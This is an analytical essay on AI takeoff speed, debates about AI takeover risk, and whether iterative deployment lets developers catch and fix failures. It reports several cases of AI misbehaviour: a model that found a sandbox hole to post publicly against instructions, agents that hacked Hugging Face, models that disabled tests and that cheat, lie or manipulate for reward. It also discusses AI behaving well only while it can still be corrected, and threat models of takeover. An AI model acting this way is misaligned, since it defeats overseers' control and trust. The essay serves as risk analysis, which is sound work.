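AI speeds up individuals more than it speeds up the whole company. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, though METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If work speeds up severalfold and progress only doubles, something else must be limiting progress.

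Part of the answer may be that people still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers gave people most of the credit for the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although some who worked on pretraining said they had developed certain solutions with an AI agent. METR similarly reported that AI at Anthropic mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own.

METR also compared AI with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The best of six AI models were cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300, because their returns fell quickly beyond that. None of the six was from the latest generation.

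A lasting doubling in the pace of AI progress would have very different consequences from a continuing acceleration. Suppose getting from AGI to superintelligence would take ten years at the old pace. At a steady double pace, it would take five. But if the pace were double in the first year, four times the old pace in the second and eight times in the third, it would take two and a half years. The first two years would bring six years' worth of progress, and half of the third would bring the remaining four.

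METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it is not confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### Whether the world would change slowly is still open

These measurements cover software and AI research, where an idea can become a working program without a new factory, so they don't show how quickly very capable AI would change the physical world. Cotra's yardstick applies only once AI can do all the intellectual work in a field, which no current system can do.

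A standard formula from economics shows what the answer depends on. Davidson used it to model how far the tasks that AI can't do hold back AI research, and it works equally well for physical technology. Suppose progress requires both thinking and physical work, such as running experiments and building equipment:

progress = (s × thinking^ρ + (1 − s) × physical work^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here s is the weight of thinking, and both inputs start at 1. The number ρ describes how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and a negative value means that the scarce input limits output. Davidson chose −0.5 based on the cases in economics he considered most similar.

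If AI makes thinking practically unlimited while physical work stays at its current level, progress can't exceed 1/(1 − s)² times the old pace, where s is the weight given to thinking. With equal weights, the limit is 4 years of progress per calendar year, and with a weight of 0.9 on thinking, it is 100. The physical bottleneck could therefore hold AI to a modest speedup or allow up to a century of progress every year, depending on how much of the work is physical.

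Physical work would probably not stay at 1, because AI could design robots to do more of it. Skeptics reply that people would first have to build those robots with today's industry. How long that would take depends on what a mind much better than ours could do with existing factories, and there is little evidence about that yet.

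## Takeoff speed in the main debates about AI risk

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) argues that takeoff speed has always been central to the disagreement about AI risk. If she is right, people who expect similar takeoffs should mostly give similar estimates of the risk. Debates since 2008 partly support this, but several participants don't fit the pattern.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could outrun the world

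The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky held the first long debate on takeoff in late 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected that a single project might find a few key insights, build an AI that could improve its own design, and within weeks or even hours have a system far more capable than anything else in the world. He relied heavily on an analogy with human evolution. Human brains differ fairly modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet humans have been to the moon, even though they couldn't redesign their own brains as an AI could.

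Hanson thought intelligence consists mostly of a huge stock of specific knowledge and tools, which many people build up a little at a time and then share or sell. He therefore considered it unlikely that a small team would get far ahead of everyone else. He compared AI to farming and industry, each of which made the world economy grow much faster without putting the first farmers or factory owners in charge of the world.

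But Hanson thought the next such transition might make the world economy double every few weeks or months, compared with roughly every fifteen years now. That would be an extremely fast takeoff by most later standards. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would capture the gains.

That disagreement led to others. If a single AI ends up with all the power, the outcome depends on its values, so its builders have to get them right in advance. Hanson expected many AIs with many owners, so he put more trust in property rights and in requiring developers to insure against harm from their systems.

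No AI system in 2008 could settle the matter, and later evidence has been mixed. After AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in 2017, Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his view, while Hanson replied that a board game is too narrow a task to be strong evidence. Language models fit both views to some extent. One fairly simple method works across an enormous range of tasks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. But it needs a vast amount of human knowledge, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, as Hanson's view would suggest.

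### Yudkowsky and Christiano on smooth or abrupt progress

In 2021, Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, who accepted far more of his premises. Both expected superintelligence eventually and thought it might take over, but they disagreed about what would come before it. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that does something extremely well, someone will build one that does it slightly less well, and businesses will already be using it. He thought that when many companies compete, they soon find the large, cheap improvements. Yudkowsky replied that inventors and investors often miss large opportunities. He also expected regulation and habit to keep early AI from changing the economy much, so dangerous AI could arrive while growth still looked normal.

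Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This test made him and Yudkowsky look further apart on AI itself than they were. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, listed what has to happen for the world to pass it. Researchers must find AI that is useful enough to double output but doesn't lead to superintelligence within four years. People must choose to build it, businesses must put it to wide use, and regulators must let them. Someone can doubt that all of this will happen in time without expecting any sudden jump in capability.

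Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, also argued that a slow takeoff was hard to reconcile with AGI arriving soon. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, then on Christiano's view the world economy should double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029, so growth should already be picking up, but Kokotajlo saw no sign of that. By his account, he mostly gave up the slow takeoff, while Christiano and Cotra mostly gave up the early arrival of AGI. Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 70%, and Christiano put it at about 30%. But Christiano agreed that if AGI did come within ten years, takeoff would be very fast. His median estimate for its length in that case was about a year, and he thought it would very likely last at least two months.

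Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for predictions they disagreed on and found few. One was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of two. It also supports the claim that progress was faster than Christiano expected more than the claim that it was less smooth.

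Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose views on takeoff were close to Christiano's, wrote in 2023 that disagreement about takeoff speed seemed to drive much of the overall disagreement between Christiano's side and Yudkowsky's. Speed could matter this much because a takeoff lasting several years would let researchers study systems fairly similar to the dangerous ones and give governments something to react to, while a takeoff lasting a month would leave little time for either.

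But Bensinger, to whom Greenblatt was writing, said that the difference hardly affected his own estimate. He was about equally pessimistic if the first AI that can do science as well as people can already destroy the world, or if people get two and a half years to work with such AI before any system is that dangerous. This was partly because nobody would know which case they were in. Six years would start to make him noticeably more hopeful.

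Greenblatt's estimates also suggest that takeoff speed explains only part of the risk. He put the probability of a sudden takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky describes at only about 5%, but the probability of an AI takeover at about 35%. Even if every sudden takeoff led to an AI takeover, at least 30 of those 35 percentage points would come from more gradual takeoffs.

### Whether the case for catastrophe needs a sudden takeoff

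The question came up again in 2025, when Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity gets only one attempt depends on a sudden leap in AI. Harms replied that the book means one attempt to align a superintelligence that could take over. He would welcome a long, slow period with weaker AI because researchers could learn a lot from it, but that practice wouldn't give them a second attempt at aligning the superintelligence.

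A commenter who agreed with Collier denied that there would be a single real target. If genetic engineers produced slightly more capable people every year, such people would eventually hold most of the important positions in companies and governments, but nobody could point to the first superhuman or the day when superhumans took over. AI might gain control in the same way, and people could correct each version as it appeared.

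Another commenter answered that the pessimistic argument requires only a level of capability at which people could no longer contain a badly aligned system, not a particular day when this happens. An optimist can deny that AI will ever reach that level, perhaps because other safeguards will have grown along with it, or argue that by then people will know how to get alignment right the first time. Gradual progress may support either argument, but the optimist still has to make one of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, likewise expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, and thinks it still makes sense to speak of a point of no return.

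Harms and his allies are right that the pessimistic case doesn't require a sudden takeoff, but it is harder to make without one, as Collier says. A sudden takeoff would leave people unprepared because they would never have worked with anything similar. If takeoff is gradual, Yudkowsky and Soares need another reason to think that people would fail. They might argue that lessons from weaker systems stop applying, or that companies would be too hurried to learn them.

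### Cotra's diagnosis of the relaxed

Cotra's theory is mainly about people who aren't worried. A decade ago, many debates about AI risk were about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now even people who are fairly skeptical of the risk often expect AGI within ten years, or within five, or think it is already here. Cotra suspects that many of them still expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world.

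Kokotajlo found this combination awkward in 2021. His objection doesn't apply to the skeptics because, if Cotra is right, most of them expect no takeoff at all. She writes that some of them think AGI will add at most half a percentage point to economic growth of about 2% a year.

Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of AGI. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI in a year or two often mean something less capable by the term than others do. Someone who counts a very good chatbot as AGI will expect a long interval between AGI and superintelligence, even if they expect superintelligence at the same date as everyone else.

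She gives three examples of disputes that depend on takeoff speed. One is whether the first country to develop AGI could impose its will on all the others. That depends on how far ahead in technology a short lead would put it. If AI brought 1.2 years of technological progress per calendar year, a country with a six-month lead would be about seven months ahead in technology. At 50 years of progress per year, it would be 25 years ahead, and at 300 years, it would be 150 years ahead. A seven-month advantage in weapons rarely decides a war, but a 150-year advantage almost certainly would.

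Another dispute is whether misaligned AI could drive humanity extinct. Cotra thinks it clearly could if it were able to design a plague that killed everyone and build machines to keep itself running without people. Both would require technology well beyond today's, so the danger is much nearer if centuries of progress can happen in a few years.

The last debate is over whether to slow AI down. Cotra would gladly accept a delay that gave people a year or two to get used to technology from 2100 before they had to deal with technology from 2200. A skeptic who expects about five years of progress in four calendar years sees little to get used to, and may think a delay would mainly postpone useful inventions.

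Cotra's diagnosis fits some prominent arguments well. Naam, for instance, objects to forecasts of imminent superintelligence by arguing that AI is far worse at real work than they imply. But she is guessing at what other people believe and cites no survey of them.

More importantly, all three disputes concern how powerful AI will be and how soon, not what AI systems will try to do with that power. A system that could easily kill everyone is much less frightening if it is well aligned, and people disagree about how likely AI systems are to be well aligned. So Cotra could be right about all three examples and still have identified only one of two large sources of disagreement.

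### People who don't fit the pattern

*AI 2027* predicts both continuous progress and great danger. Cotra says that in its model the intellectual abilities of AI grow rapidly but smoothly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) explains that in the scenario AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. This position shows that smooth progress needn't be reassuring, but it doesn't count against Cotra, because a takeoff of about a year is fast by her standard too.

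Their level of alarm has also followed their estimates of speed, as she would predict. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would move the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Then METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI to become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. Lifland's median for that milestone had been about 2030, and he now says he is very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what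 AI companies had already said, but he still gives the same milestone a probability not far below 50%.

Geoffrey Irving's views are harder to reconcile with Cotra's theory. Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Reed (2026), who interviewed him for a podcast. That leaves no time for decades of adjustment. Yet Irving thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, although he says nobody has a strong argument that they will.

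In August 2026, Irving debated Yudkowsky at a conference. They began by taking turns naming beliefs that the other might reject and showing with their hands how strongly they disagreed. *Transcript* (gustaf 2026) records Yudkowsky's first as the belief that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI whose work people can't easily check. The two may also disagree about takeoff, but they chose to start with the difficulty of alignment. Irving's relative hopefulness can hardly come from a belief that superintelligence is far off.

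### What Christiano changed his mind about

Christiano was for years the leading defender of gradual takeoff, so his present alarm is a useful test. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety co-founded by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and told his audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

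He said the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect people to take the fastest route. He also warned that no one can derive such a number from a quantitative model or past cases, so any figure is a subjective opinion.

Christiano has changed his mind about the speed of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his most obvious mistake was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". He said this was already true a year earlier. His view then shifted a lot further in the autumn of 2026 because of METR's report on Anthropic and how well AI had begun to do research in mathematics and computer science.

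He thinks mathematics may be a preview for machine learning. In his second lecture he argued that AI had brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, but said companies are also investing far more in automating it. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

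Much of this apparent reversal on takeoff follows from what he believed in 2021. He thought then that if AGI came within ten years, takeoff would probably last about a year. But he doubted that AGI would come so soon, and didn't think the arguments supported even a 20% chance of it. Once he came to expect AGI soon, his old views implied a fast takeoff. So he has revised his forecast of when AI will become very powerful much more than his view of how takeoff works. A one-year rise to superintelligence could still pass his 2018 test for a slow takeoff, if new factories took so long to build that world output first doubled over four years.

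His view of alignment has changed less. He was explaining how AI might seize control well before the recent acceleration, for example in Christiano (2023), *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. In April 2023, he put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%. This isn't directly comparable to his coin flip, which assumes that developers take the fastest and easiest route, but it shows that he didn't think alignment was solved. Mowshowitz remarks that, except for the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

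In the lectures, Christiano argued that current training produces models that want high scores and that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He called the available fixes promising but partial. In his interview with Patel, he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He told BetaKit, in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, that even reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he helped to invent, "will probably break down at some point".

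Most of what Christiano has learned about alignment supports his old worries. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their evaluation. He thinks the agents went through nearly the same stages as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that they didn't treat people as obstacles or aim to control everything.

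His alarm depends heavily on both speed and alignment, as a rough calculation shows. Multiplying a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year by an even chance of losing control of it gives a risk of about 17%. That is consistent with his statement that the risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. The result would be less than 2% if he put the chance of losing control at one in twenty, or if he kept it even but put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in thirty.

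Christiano's and Cotra's recent warnings shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence, because METR's report has influenced both of them and they are married, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. According to the same article, even most people who worry about an AI takeover think it is more likely years away than months.

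### Whether optimism needs a slow takeoff

Optimism doesn't require a slow takeoff. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can expect superintelligence in two years and still expect things to go well. Irving is not that confident, but he expects superintelligence very soon and still thinks the companies' plans might succeed. An optimist might also expect a fast takeoff but think humanity could recover from a failure. Mowshowitz suspects that many people disagree with Christiano about recovery. Christiano thinks an incident like the Hugging Face hack could be very hard to recover from if the AI involved were several generations more capable.

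A slow takeoff is not enough to prevent catastrophe either. Greenblatt expected a takeoff lasting years and still put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. If AI systems gain control gradually, people may have many opportunities to correct them, but must still notice what is wrong, know how to fix it and be willing to do so.

Cotra attributes to most skeptics the view that AI will never get far beyond people and that technology will keep improving at about its old pace. This view comes much closer to being sufficient, because AI would then lack most of the means to overpower humanity. But it is a much stronger view than expecting a slow takeoff. What Cotra calls a slow takeoff would still turn the world into something out of science fiction within years, so an argument for one does not support the view that there will be no takeoff.

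How much a slow takeoff helps also depends on how hard alignment is. If ordinary training is enough to align a superintelligence, people don't need the extra years. If no institution like today's could solve the problem, as Yudkowsky believes, a few more years probably won't prevent catastrophe. The extra time matters most if alignment is difficult but researchers could solve it with several years of work on systems close to the dangerous ones. People who hold this intermediate view have good reason to worry much more if they come to expect a faster takeoff.

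## Deploying gradually and learning from mistakes

Extra years before superintelligence would help only if people learned something useful in them. OpenAI plans to learn through iterative deployment, which it doesn't regard as a compromise between safety and business. It argued in early 2025 that if progress is continuous, deployment helps safety because developers learn from real use and society gets time to adapt.

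*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, in which two outsiders try to state OpenAI's position as strongly as possible, adds that holding systems back can make progress less gradual for everyone else. If a company keeps three models to itself and releases the fourth, the public gets the fourth without having learned from using the first three.

### The case for trial and error

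The usual example is Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 tried to break up a New York Times journalist's marriage and went on a jealous tirade when it failed. Collier notes in her review that by 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility had become extremely rare. Harms answers in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that models can go wrong without being hostile. Some have drawn users into delusions, and some have quietly disabled the tests their code was supposed to pass. Collier replies that developers had fixed several such problems and could probably fix most of the rest with current techniques, but weren't making it a priority.

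OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the company gave a limited group of staff access to a model that can work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model was attempting a contest whose rules called for a public post, but OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted publicly. After several such failures, OpenAI paused access, turned them into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of one action at a time. It then restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, although agents it was testing hacked Hugging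 Face that same month.

The commenter who compared superhuman AI to a gradual programme of genetic engineering derives a general argument from cases like Sydney: if no single release decides the outcome, developers can correct each system's faults in the next. The argument has five premises:

1. Failures occur while people can still survive them.
2. People notice the failures.
3. Developers can repair them in time.
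4. The repairs carry over to stronger systems.
5. No single release has to be right first time.

Sydney is good evidence for the first three, at least for obvious faults that embarrass a company. It is weaker evidence that repairs carry over, and no evidence about a release that could take over the world.

Harms rejects the last premise. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers spot too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Everything engineers know about spacecraft is relevant, but their first attempt still has to work. Collier replies, in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that AI might surpass human experts for a long time without being able to seize control alone. Designing a biological weapon, for example, might take many slow real-world experiments, and whether any takeover succeeds also depends on how people and other AI systems respond. If she is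 right, there is a wide range of capability in which failures are serious but survivable.

An optimist can also do without the last premise. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Christiano as saying that he agrees people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and also that they can still learn something from earlier failures. This version is easier to defend, but it relies much more on the fourth premise, because the lessons from weaker systems must be good enough for people to get the first really dangerous one right.

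### Which premises need gradual progress

The five premises don't all need progress to be gradual in the same sense.

| Premise | Smooth progress | Slow progress | Slow impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are survivable | Needed, unless impact is slow | Makes little difference | Can replace smooth progress |
| People notice them | Helps | Helps with delayed harms | Makes little difference |
| Developers repair them in time | Makes little difference | Needed, unless developers can pause | Helps |
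| Repairs carry over | Needed in most cases | Makes little difference | Makes little difference |
| No release has to be right first time | Needed, unless impact is slow | Helps | Can replace smooth progress |

A sudden jump is dangerous mainly because it could skip the range that Collier describes, so that the first serious failure is one we can't recover from. Slow impact could prevent that, because even a very capable system can do only limited damage if it controls little and needs years to build the factories that would give it more control. But slow impact doesn't make a repair designed for one system work on a very different one.

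Whether developers can fix faults in time depends on how quickly capability grows relative to how long repairs take. Suppose that finding and fixing a fault takes eight weeks. If capability doubles every seventeen weeks, which is close to the recent pace of METR's time horizon, the newest system becomes about 39% more capable during each repair. If capability doubles every two weeks instead, it doubles four times during each repair, so the newest system is sixteen times as capable as the one that failed by the time the fix is ready.

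Progress can be continuous in both cases, with capability growing by about 0.6% a day in the slower case and 5% a day in the faster one. So continuous progress, which OpenAI's reasoning assumes, doesn't guarantee time for repairs.

Suppose also that six doublings separate the first serious failures from the first system that could take over. At the slower pace, developers have almost two years, enough for twelve repairs in a row. At the faster pace, they have twelve weeks, enough for one. Several teams could repair different faults at the same time, but they couldn't start on a fault that shows up only after an earlier one is fixed.

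These figures are illustrative, and repairs might speed up too. To keep making two repairs per doubling at the faster pace, developers would have to cut the time for each repair from eight weeks to less than one. AI might help them write fixes that quickly. Watching for faults could be harder to speed up, because OpenAI now worries about models that act on their own for days or even weeks, and developers can't see how a two-week run ends until the two weeks are over.

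### Wentworth on faults that trial and error leaves in place

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) begins by granting much of the optimists' case. He thinks humanity probably survives if people can see the problems with AI and work through them. So if AI kills everyone, it will probably be because something broke the cycle of testing and correction. A fast takeoff could break it, and so could an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. But Wentworth doesn't think these are among the most robust ways for the cycle to fail, and he spends most of the essay on more ordinary ones.

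One way learning from mistakes can fail, according to Wentworth, is that people's attempts to fix a problem only hide it. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors but customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback hides problems in AI in the same way. It rewards whatever looks good to a human rater, which removes some faults and makes the remaining ones harder to see. The AI needn't be clever or deceptive for this to happen, because training favours whatever the raters tend to overlook.

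People may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. It works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have told them if they had asked, but testing how well the generator produces power wouldn't have revealed the danger.

An AI adviser could suggest the right questions, but people might be unable to judge its advice. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching an enemy prepare gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. If one adviser tells him that the powder will explode and another that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places, he has no easy way to tell who is right. Some harms also take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people became clear only after decades of large-scale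 use.

The last difficulty, which Wentworth takes from Christiano, concerns goals that people can't measure. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Developers who can measure only approval will keep getting better at producing it.

A slow takeoff would help with a problem like leaded petrol, because the harm might show up before AI became far more powerful. It would do little about the dashboard, which could mislead the executive for ten years as easily as for one. Wentworth's essay therefore gives good reason to think that gradual progress isn't enough to make iterative deployment work.

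The essay is less informative about how likely such failures are. Its opening argument is about where researchers should direct their effort. Even if trial and error would work in 95% of possible futures, most of the catastrophes could still occur in the other 5%. Trial and error can also be more or less feasible, since developers can often find ways to get better feedback, for instance by testing a model in ways that don't depend on what raters like.

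Wentworth considers the objection that organisations constantly hide problems, yet humanity is still here. He answers that twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone. His answer is fair, and it shows how much the optimistic argument depends on failures being survivable. Organisations often discovered their hidden problems through a disaster, and they could learn from it only because people survived.

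OpenAI's repair of its long-running model is weak evidence against his gloomier view of training. OpenAI reports that improving the model on tests built from real incidents also made it behave more safely in use. But it checked the new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had already misbehaved, so the check covered faults the company knew about. Several weeks without visible problems afterwards could mean that the model was fixed or that its remaining faults had become harder to see.

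### Whether repairs carry over

A fix can fail to carry over even within a single system. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quoted in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users still found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the training.

Greater capability can also remove a protection that nobody deliberately built. When earlier OpenAI models were blocked by a sandbox, they gave up and returned to the user. The long-running model kept trying until it got out. The older models had stayed inside partly because they lacked persistence, so their good record was weak evidence of how a more persistent model would behave.

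Harms gives a reason to expect a larger change of this kind. An AI that clearly can't take over the world gains nothing by planning to, so it may never develop such plans. The first AI to scheme seriously might then be the first that could succeed. He doesn't claim to know that this will happen, and says people he has heard from disagree about how similar the first dangerous system will be to current models.

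Optimists concede part of this. Collier agrees that we shouldn't expect techniques that worked on a small model from 2023 to work on much more capable and autonomous systems. OpenAI calls what it learns from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. But a general method can still work where a particular fix doesn't. Training a model against hostile outbursts may not stop it from breaking out of a sandbox, but developers can turn either kind of incident into a new test. Anthropic's automated audits measured misbehaviour across several models in 2025 and helped to reduce it. This is evidence that methods can carry over to new models, but only over a few months and between models of the same general kind.

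Small steps should make transfer more likely. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* describes a process in which people align a system slightly weaker than AGI, use it to help align AGI, and then use both to help align the next system. People never have to align a superintelligence by themselves, and each generation of AI only has to help align a successor not much more capable than itself.

More steps also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose there are ten steps to superintelligence, each with a 4% chance that a serious fault slips through unnoticed. The chance of this happening at least once is about 34%. With twenty steps of half the size and a 2% chance each, it is almost the same, about 33%. If halving the step cuts the chance to 1%, the total falls to about 18%. So smaller steps reduce the overall risk much only if the risk per step falls faster than the step size.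 That may well happen for faults that developers can spot by comparing a model with its predecessor, but it is less likely for faults that both models share.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response to Wentworth, examines whether careful iteration could make an AI fully correctable from a more favourable starting point, in which the AI is fairly powerful, more or less under control, and mostly willing to accept correction in familiar situations. It still describes an attempt to build a correctable superintelligence as reckless and likely to fail.

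### Whether developers can slow down

If progress is too fast for repairs, developers could pause until the repairs are finished. In the example where capability doubles every two weeks, pausing for eight weeks after each serious failure would let the fix arrive before any stronger system did. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI promises to significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers of releasing systems come to outweigh the benefits. The company has since said it might restrict risky models to trusted users or controlled settings.

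But restricting release is not enough if the company keeps building and using stronger models itself. The long-running model escaped its sandbox during internal use. To gain time for repairs, a developer might also have to pause training and internal use, and its competitors might not wait.

A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* objects that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology. The essay replies that companies still have some influence, and may find it easiest to coordinate while there are only a few leading developers, most of them Western and at least officially concerned about safety. It also argues that slowing down too early could backfire, because if research stops while chip production continues, the unused computing power could make progress more abrupt when research resumes.

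Another commenter guesses that a six-month pause now would leave about three fewer months later, when AI is more capable. A third thinks time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it. If both guesses are right, the pause would gain six months now and lose the equivalent of thirty. But if each later month were worth less than two months now, the pause would be worthwhile. The calculation also depends on chip production continuing, and the third commenter thinks chip factories might be easier to slow down than software.

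Developers also need to recognise when to stop. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, complained that the company's 2025 statement encourages it to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Hidden faults of the kind Wentworth describes would rarely produce such evidence, so a company that waited for it could release a dangerous system without breaking its own rule.

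### How much the argument depends on each shared premise

The argument from iterative deployment assumes that progress is gradual. If capability jumps instead, the argument fails unless the impact is slow enough that the first serious failure is survivable. If progress is smooth but too fast for repairs to keep up, the argument is weaker, and its remaining strength depends mainly on whether developers can pause.

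The argument also weakens without the similarity premise. Engineers learn from failures in many technologies, and they could do so with AI systems very unlike language models. They would lose many of their existing fixes, but they might start again on weak versions of the new kind of system. The argument would fail, however, if someone found a much better method and immediately ran it in data centres built for the old one, because the change of method would then also bring a jump in capability.

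The early-warning premise matters most because it includes two of the argument's own steps, that failures are survivable and that people notice them. If serious failures stay hidden until they are fatal, or if people see them and do nothing, the argument fails even if takeoff lasts thirty years. Developers can try to provoke failures in controlled tests before any occur in real use, but a failure in a test is also an early warning. Without any warnings, developers would have to understand a system well enough to predict its faults, and would no longer be learning from mistakes.

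## The assumption that early failures will be seen and acted on

After an AI system fails, developers might fix the problem, customers and insurers might punish the company if its product caused harm, and governments might pass laws. All three kinds of optimism depend on the early-warning premise, but they differ in who has to see the failure and what that person can do about it.

### From failure to correction

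Inside a company, correction starts when an employee notices something odd or a monitoring tool flags it. Someone has to work out what it means and tell a colleague who has the authority to stop the work. The company then finds the cause, repairs it and checks the repair. This process seems most likely to fail between noticing and stopping. Many alarms are false, stopping an experiment is expensive, and the engineer who sees the first sign may not know what other teams have seen. The number of alarms also makes this harder. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

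Markets correct a company through its income. When customers learn that a product caused harm, they go elsewhere or insurers charge the company more, so the company spends more on safety to win customers back. This works best if the buyer suffers the harm. If an AI agent deletes a business's files, the business will soon look for another supplier. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* cites reports that several US banks are restricting what their own agents can access.

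The argument is weakest where it assumes that harm reduces sales, because AI agents can harm people who never bought them. Compulsory insurance of the kind Hanson proposed could help, since an insurer that has to compensate victims will want its clients to be careful. But insurers set prices largely from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. No insurer could pay for human extinction either, so none has a financial reason to charge for the risk. Insurance would prevent a catastrophe only if the precautions that reduce ordinary claims also reduced the risk of catastrophe.

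For a government to act on an early failure, officials have to learn of it, understand it and agree on a rule. A legislature then has to pass the rule, and an agency has to enforce it, before much more dangerous systems arrive. Passing a law is usually the slowest step, but the process can also fail at the first step, because officials seldom hear about a failure inside a company unless the company tells them. Reporting laws address this only if they cover the right events. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face intrusion but may not require one for future incidents.

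An unreliable correction process can still work if failures are frequent. Suppose a correction takes five steps, each of which works 80% of the time. A single failure then leads to a correction only about 33% of the time. If ten failures occur and the outcome of each is independent of the others, at least one leads to a correction about 98% of the time. But the outcomes aren't independent if the same step breaks for the same reason every time, for example because the company always decides that stopping would cost too much.

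### Why a slow takeoff might bring no warnings

A slow takeoff gives people more time to notice failures, but it doesn't make AI systems fail where people can see them. If a system with unintended aims understands that developers retrain any model that misbehaves, it has a reason to behave well for as long as anyone could still correct it. The extra time would then mostly produce a longer and more misleading record of good behaviour.

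A fast takeoff, however, may begin with many visible accidents. Christiano thinks superintelligence could be very close, yet he said in his lectures that the field has already seen roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad. On his view, people have already had warnings but may not have years left to act on them.

The speed of takeoff matters more for acting on a warning than for getting one. A government that needs three years to pass a law gains a lot from a slow takeoff, while a company that can stop an experiment within an hour gains less, unless it also needs time for repairs.

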